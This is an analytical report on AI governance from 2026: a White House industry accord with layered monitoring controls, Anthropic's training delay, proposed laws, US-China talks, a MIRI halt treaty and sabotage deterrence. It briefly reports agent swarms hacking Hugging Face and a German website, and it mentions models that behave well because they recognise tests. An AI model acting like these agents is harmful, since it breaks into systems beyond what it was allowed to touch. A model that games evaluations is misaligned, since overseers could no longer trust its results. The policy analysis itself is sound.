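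The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, had appeared in July. Its 1,171 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. None of the first 20 people listed worked at Musk's company. The signatories asked for the tools to slow down together but did not call for a slowdown, and their signatures did not commit their employers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

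Amodei's essay of 12 September was more specific. The acceleration since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had changed his mind. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators, the one step it could take without anyone else's agreement.

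Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all endorsed the proposal within hours, according to Parekh. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington soon called the idea a hoax. Musk's reply counts somewhat against the prediction that he would never slow down. But endorsing a proposal is much easier than delaying a model, and the essay gave no rate of progress for him to accept or refuse.

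### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Huang. The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, holds the text, which is about a page long. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls:

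1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
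4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Banks use a similar structure, in which the people who manage a risk, the people who check them and the auditors report upwards separately. It can catch a problem that one team misses or hides, but it depends on senior people to act on what they hear. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously if they had reached it.

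The accord does not limit automation. A company could let agents run all its research and still comply fully, as long as it monitored them and an auditor found the monitoring adequate. The accord also does not require a person to make any of the decisions. It sets no threshold at which a company must stop, so auditors would be checking each company's controls against that company's own aims.

The accord also has no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which may include breaking a public promise, but it would be hard to prove deception from a one-page list of things companies should do.

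The signatories also have no means of checking one another. If Meta's auditor found that the company's controls had failed, the auditor would report it to Meta's board, and the accord would not require anyone to tell Anthropic. The companies did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to negotiate stronger terms, within the limits of competition law.

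Despite these gaps, nearly the right American companies signed the accord. They were the five developers that a limit on automated research would need to include, and Nvidia, which could help trace the chips. So it was quite easy to get the main American companies to sign a single document, at least one that required little of them.

The accord's backers viewed it differently. According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Amodei later wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That is a generous reading, since an outside auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the third layer without anything like an employee's access.

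Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The companies now had senior officials to deal with, but there was still nothing in the accord for those officials to enforce.

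### Did anyone slow down?

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Parekh reports that the start moved from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart; it is nearly half of a three-month lead.

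At the same time, Anthropic adopted the 14-day waiting period and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. It also put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

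Anthropic gave something up by taking these measures, and they are the best evidence so far that a leading developer will hold back without a law or a matching promise from its rivals. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's trading proves little, but it does not support the idea that investors always punish caution.

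The effect on the pace of progress is probably modest. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, the company would still have made about nine months' worth in those six months, and it could keep improving existing models during the delay. Pausing releases slows research even less, because staff can still use unreleased models internally.

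The delay was also a poor signal to rivals. Anthropic announced it only at the end of the month in which training should have begun, so rivals could not have matched it at the start. They had to take Amodei's word for it, although the METR team working inside the company might be able to confirm the dates. Amodei describes the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

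OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced a comparable delay. OpenAI did let in outside evaluators in November, and Altman said in September that it would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Listing later might ease pressure from shareholders, but it does not limit what the company trains. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time. By mid-November, two months after their chiefs agreed that the industry should slow down, both OpenAI and Anthropic had new models at the top of Epoch AI's index.

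There is even less evidence that any company has increased human review, and the available evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic and OpenAI both handed much more work to agents during 2026, and Anthropic made software the default approver of its programming agent's actions. Anthropic's figures on automated research predate the accord, so they would not reflect any later change. Moving 100 people into safety work might also improve oversight, but designing a better monitor is different from having a person approve an agent's actions. No signatory appears to have published evidence that it has all four of the accord's layers in place.

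### What would make the promises binding?

The accord said it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Amodei's November essay outlines such a law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh compares its five parts with Anthropic's voluntary steps. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block internal training as well as releases. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The other two parts are the longer waiting period and the capability thresholds of his pacing rule.

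Such a law would supply most of what the accord lacks, since somebody outside the company could order it to stop. But it would limit automated research only for a waiting period of 60 or 90 days, after which a company could let the new model do any amount of the research. The law would need a separate clause to require that people approve particular decisions.

Amodei still rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the federal law to be a minimum that US states could exceed. By the start of December his outline was still an essay. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

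Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for signs that people could lose control of a system. But the Act's ban on deploying untested systems would not by itself stop a company from using AI to automate its research.

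Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the bipartisan Great American AI Act in June 2026. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules the same week. Khan notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the substance of recent and pending state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Copying California's law nationally would make disclosure binding but would leave automation and the pace of research to the companies.

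None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses, as Parekh notes, which may help supporters of regulation. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Why have the promises been so weak?

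Axios has described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody raced. The clauses about competitors in their safety policies fit this account well. So does Amodei's request for a law binding Anthropic and everyone else, because a company trapped in a race should welcome a rule that also stops its rivals. Anthropic's six-week delay fits less well, since in a strict prisoner's dilemma no company would slow down alone.

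Events in September partly tested Katja Grace's suggestion that the problem may be easier than people suppose. The four executives she had in mind, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, all endorsed slowing down on the same day, and their companies signed an agreement together before the end of the month. The executives had the access to one another that she thought they could use, but the agreement did not slow any of their companies. It did not propose a pause and came from a president who opposed regulation, so this was not a fair test of whether they could have agreed on one. But it does suggest that bringing the leaders together is a small part of getting them to coordinate.

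Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks the companies are acting out of self-interest and should not be left to police themselves. The record partly supports him. Companies signed the accord, which required little of them, and relaxed their safety policies when those policies might have held them back. OpenAI did not give its researchers the computing power it had promised them. But a company that cared only about profit would have little reason to ask for inspectors who could block its internal training, unless it expected the rule to hurt its rivals more.

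Karpf's conclusion doesn't depend on the companies' motives. Selfish companies will break promises that become expensive, and sincere companies trapped by competition will break them when a rival gets too close. Either way, the promises would need an outside body that could check them and penalize violations, and only a government can make a company submit to one. Grace's more hopeful view would gain support if two or more developers jointly delayed a model, on terms each could verify, before any law required it.

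## Could the United States and China hold each other to an agreement?

The American and Chinese governments have authority over every developer at or near the frontier, but no court or police force has authority over both governments. If they reached an agreement, each would have to detect and penalize the other's breaches itself. By December 2026 they had agreed on general statements about human control, further talks and a channel for warnings, but none of these included a way to check compliance.

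### What the two governments have agreed

President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It committed the United States to little that was new, because American policy since 2022 had already required a human in the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

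The Lima statement is narrower than that policy because it covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still analyse the radar data, judge that an attack had begun and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree or refuse. Neither government offered a way to check the promise, and neither is likely to let the other inspect its launch procedures.

The broader talks of that period, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of US president. The United States had sent technical experts and China had sent political and foreign-policy officials, which the American think tank Brookings describes as a mismatch.

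Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. After Xi's state visit later that month, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the channel and said the next round would be in November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

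The hotline announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. In the spring of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about an event like that. Washington also might not find out in time, since OpenAI itself learned of the attack on Hugging Face only from the victim. A government that kept quiet about an incident could therefore claim that it hadn't known.

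The hotline therefore can't verify anything, but it could still prevent a mistake. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments that deeply mistrust each other could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. A quick call might help if the caller could offer evidence.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced a further understanding about military AI, which he worded in several ways in one interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. If a general ordered an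 air campaign and an AI system then picked every target, that would satisfy the last version but violate the first.

The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. In Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate more, prevent AI risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

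Little else had followed by early December. On 11 November the two countries were still setting up the warning channel, according to remarks by Bessent in Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). The November round of talks was still pending on the 24th, and neither government appears to have said since then that it took place. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to write AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). A day earlier, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported that he opposed global regulation. He may not have contradicted himself, since rules for two countries need not be global. No text of the rules has appeared. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

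### What Chinese officials and researchers propose

According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said at the White House in September that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and keep it under human control. The account does not mention inspections or limits on training. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. It also opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain, which in practice means American chip controls.

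Chinese researchers have proposed narrower forms of cooperation. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete, and finds it remarkable that their governments went more than two years without official talks. Tsinghua CISS, where Xiao is deputy director, is concerned about cyber incidents and about small groups or even individuals using AI to gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Neither government would benefit from the spread of those capabilities, so neither has much reason to cheat on an agreement to prevent it. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. None of these writers speaks for the Chinese government, which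 may want less cooperation than they do.

According to the Reuters story, Washington is worried about a future Chinese model that can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos, and about Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models. It wants any such distillation to stop, while Beijing's priority is fewer restrictions on its companies.

Trade officials are handling both lists. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first round took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, and Reuters' sources expected Bessent to lead for the United States. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had predicted that this would steer the talks towards export controls and the governance of models. They also see an advantage in using trade teams, which meet often and have a stable channel. But either side could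 give up a safety measure in exchange for a lower tariff, or suspend the AI talks over a trade dispute about something unrelated, such as soybeans.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. That would still be progress, because any rule with a capability threshold needs such a definition. A participant in seven years of unofficial talks on AI and national security told Brookings (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. An official agreement would have to work the same way.

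### Amodei's ladder

Amodei, who wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, has described a series of possible agreements, each more tempting to break than the last. The two countries could begin by banning narrow dangerous uses of AI, then test models jointly before release, and eventually limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

| Agreement | What a cheat would gain | How the other side might notice |
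|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Usually little | Spies, defectors, tests of public models, traces of an attack |
| Joint testing before release | A few weeks' head start in the market | An untested release is public, and a swapped model answers differently |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Possibly a lasting lead | Inspectors and chip accounting, or stronger models months later |

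A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is an easy first step. A state that broke it would save a few minutes in a launch but risk starting a nuclear war by mistake. The other side would have trouble detecting a breach, but with so little to gain, even a small chance of being caught may be enough to deter one. However, governments can disagree about which weapons are worth having, and the Soviet Union kept making biological weapons after it had agreed to give them up.

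Other narrow bans would be harder to keep. States value hacking for espionage and war, so a ban on AI-run cyberattacks would require them to give up something useful. An attack leaves traces, but attackers can route it through other countries, and the accused government can blame criminals.

Joint testing would be unequal at first. The US government's CAISI already tests Chinese models without China's permission, because companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights. Chinese testers cannot download a closed American model, so American companies would have to provide more new access than Chinese ones. A developer might submit a weakened version and release a stronger one, but testers could put the same questions to both and compare the answers. Testers would have more trouble with a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.

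An agreement to test models before release would also not cover models that a company never releases. The company could keep its best model internal and use it to build the next one, and it would gain more from this than from any other form of cheating.

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would cover that internal work. But the side that broke it might get so far ahead that the other could no longer penalize it, and the evidence of a violation would be inside the laboratories. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration. Chinese inspectors would need to do at least as well at an American company, when the US government might prefer them to fail. A speed limit is therefore hardly worth signing without inspectors inside the companies and some accounting for chips.

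The early steps would help with the later ones. To test models together, officials would have to agree on definitions, set up secure rooms and get to know their counterparts. But if both countries keep a ban that neither wants to break, neither learns much about whether the other would pass up a chance at a lasting lead. Progress has also been slow. The two countries took 22 months to get from the Lima statement to an agreement to set up a hotline.

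### The treaty MIRI researchers proposed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty that would skip most of the intermediate steps. It would halt progress towards AI much smarter than people until researchers knew how to make it safe, which Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI think could take decades. They believe that such AI, built with anything like current methods, would probably cause human extinction.

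The United States and China would lead the coalition and start as the only members of its Executive Council. The council could admit other powerful states, but keeping it small would let it change the rules quickly. The treaty would divide training runs into three groups by the number of arithmetic operations:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and officials monitor the run.
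- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model freely.

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the computing that the upper limit allows. A single server with eight H100 chips could reach the lower limit in about five weeks if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need. They also expect better algorithms to keep increasing what developers can achieve with the permitted computing.

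For that reason the treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as ways to train large models without large data centres. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the proposal, since a few people can develop a new algorithm on paper and keep it secret.

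Governments would find existing AI chips, gather them into monitored facilities, and track new chips from the factory onwards. Intelligence services would look for hidden chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, tips from staff and challenge inspections. The United States and China would each be free to gather its own evidence, so neither would have to rely on a joint inspectorate.

The treaty also needs the rest of the world to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up with them, probably in a couple of years. The coalition would offer members security and access to computing for permitted uses. States that stayed out could face sanctions and visa bans and lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of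 them still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would forgo useful AI, inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They also see some risk that authoritarian governments would abuse the system, though less than on the current path. They concede that the political will for such a treaty did not exist when they wrote. A year later, Trump and Xi had not publicly discussed any limit on training.

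Amodei objects to a full halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That is a strong argument against the United States pausing alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that binds China equally, unless China can cheat. The disagreement is therefore mostly about verification. Anyone who puts the danger well below MIRI's estimate will also object to waiting decades for better AI, because it could speed up medicine and science. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the wait.

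Another problem is that the draft treaty was meant to stop AI development before AI could automate AI research, and by August 2026 Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research. Because the draft would let people keep using existing AI, companies would still have models able to do much of the forbidden research if it took effect in 2027. The treaty would then have to rely more on its ban on research than on its limits on training.

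### Do chip controls bring an agreement closer?

Export controls on chips give the United States something to bargain with. Even with a licence, Chinese companies may buy nothing better than Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. He thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. The United States could offer better chips in return for inspections and threaten to withhold them again after a breach. Withholding them would do the United States relatively little harm.

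Washington may be unwilling to offer to lift its chip controls in return for an agreement. Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. If the controls exist to preserve that lead, Washington won't lift them whatever Beijing signs, and Beijing gains nothing by signing. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. H200s are second-tier, and China may still want the best chips, but the low demand suggests that Beijing would accept slower progress to avoid depending on American permission.

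Controls could also make agreement less likely. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to strain the improving relationship. China can reasonably read these controls as an attempt to hold it back, and it may suspect that an American proposal to limit training has the same purpose. But the Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and Bessent announced the military understanding afterwards, so the new controls did not stop the two governments from talking. The two governments have not yet tried to negotiate anything that would require either of them to give up much.

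Over the longer term, the controls encourage China to build a complete chip industry of its own. If it succeeds, the United States will lose its bargaining tool, and inspectors will find it harder to count Chinese chips because they can no longer rely on the sales records of a few foreign suppliers. The United States therefore has the most leverage early on. It could use that leverage by selling China better chips only for declared data centres, with hardware that reports its location. China would get computing power, and the United States could at least see where those chips were. If China moved them, the United States could stop supplying more, though it could not take back those it had sold.

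### Threatening to disrupt a dangerous project

A government that cannot verify its rival's promises might rely on threats instead. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which would require no treaty or inspections. Each power would threaten to sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate it with AI. A power might begin by secretly interfering with a training run and, if that failed, go as far as attacking data centres.

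The threat depends on what each side thinks the other is doing. Let q be the chance, in one government's view, that a rival's project is dangerous, L its loss if such a project succeeds, and K the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking makes sense when

qL > K.

If K is a tenth of L, a suspicion of over 10% is enough to justify an attack. The threat of attack might deter a dangerous project, but it also endangers harmless ones, because secret projects tend to look suspicious. If an inspection lowered the suspicion from 20% to 2%, the rival would no longer have a reason to attack. Verification thus makes deterrence safer, and even a government that relied on threats would have a reason to let its rival inspect its projects.

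Deterrence also needs a target that an attacker can find and destroy. A new data centre that draws a gigawatt is easy to see, but a company can automate its research inside buildings it already has. Once a model is finished, an attacker would have to destroy every copy. If the sabotage is secret, the victim may not know it is being punished, and so may not learn which line it crossed.

An accident could also be mistaken for sabotage. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips or bad data. If a Chinese run failed while the United States was threatening sabotage, officials in Beijing might blame the United States and retaliate. An American denial over the hotline would not prove them wrong, since the United States would also deny sabotage it had carried out.

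Threats are a poor substitute for an agreement to keep human control. If a company switches off a human approval step, other states have no physical target to attack. A government that expects sudden attacks on its data centres also has reason to automate its defences, because people may react too slowly. Deterrence is more useful as a penalty for breaking an agreement, as in the MIRI treaty, which combines inspections with the threat of disruption. Even then, a threat to attack a nuclear-armed state is much less believable than a threat against a small country, and the two states that matter most, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons.

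### Armed forces and other countries

Governments usually want to keep their armed forces out of any inspection scheme. Exempting military computing could undermine limits on training, because it might leave enough unmonitored chips for a very large run. If the exemption also covered research, a government could move a forbidden project to a military site. Without an exemption, each side would have to show the other where its military computers were and some of what they did. The two governments might compromise by declaring how many chips their forces have, but not where they are, and letting inspectors check the total against factory records.

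Frontier developers make it harder to separate civilian work from military work because they may sell the same model to a bank and a defence ministry. Chinese inspectors in an American developer's offices could learn about both kinds of work, so the United States might keep them away from the teams whose work worried China.

The understanding about humans in military decisions has a different weakness. If either side believed the other had let AI decide when to fire, it would be tempted to do the same to avoid being slower, and it could not easily check whether its belief was correct. Sealed records of firing orders might help after a clash, but each government would have to keep them in peacetime and then show some to its rival when it would least want to.

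Other countries could undermine an agreement between the United States and China even if both kept it. Some host data centres where Chinese companies rent American chips, so inspectors would need their consent. Others could buy chips and build on open models. MIRI estimates that they would need about two years to catch up if the United States and China stopped, which would give the two time to persuade them to join. Those countries might resent limits that two rivals had negotiated without them, and many would ask for something in return, as poorer members of the Montreal Protocol did.

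Taiwan is the most difficult case. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that an agreement would have to count, so inspectors would need its production records. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and objects to treating its government as a separate party, so inspectors might have to get the records from the company itself. Xi warned at the Shenzhen meeting that the United States must handle Taiwan properly to avoid serious upheaval in relations. A crisis over the island could end an AI agreement for reasons unrelated to AI, and a war there could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips.
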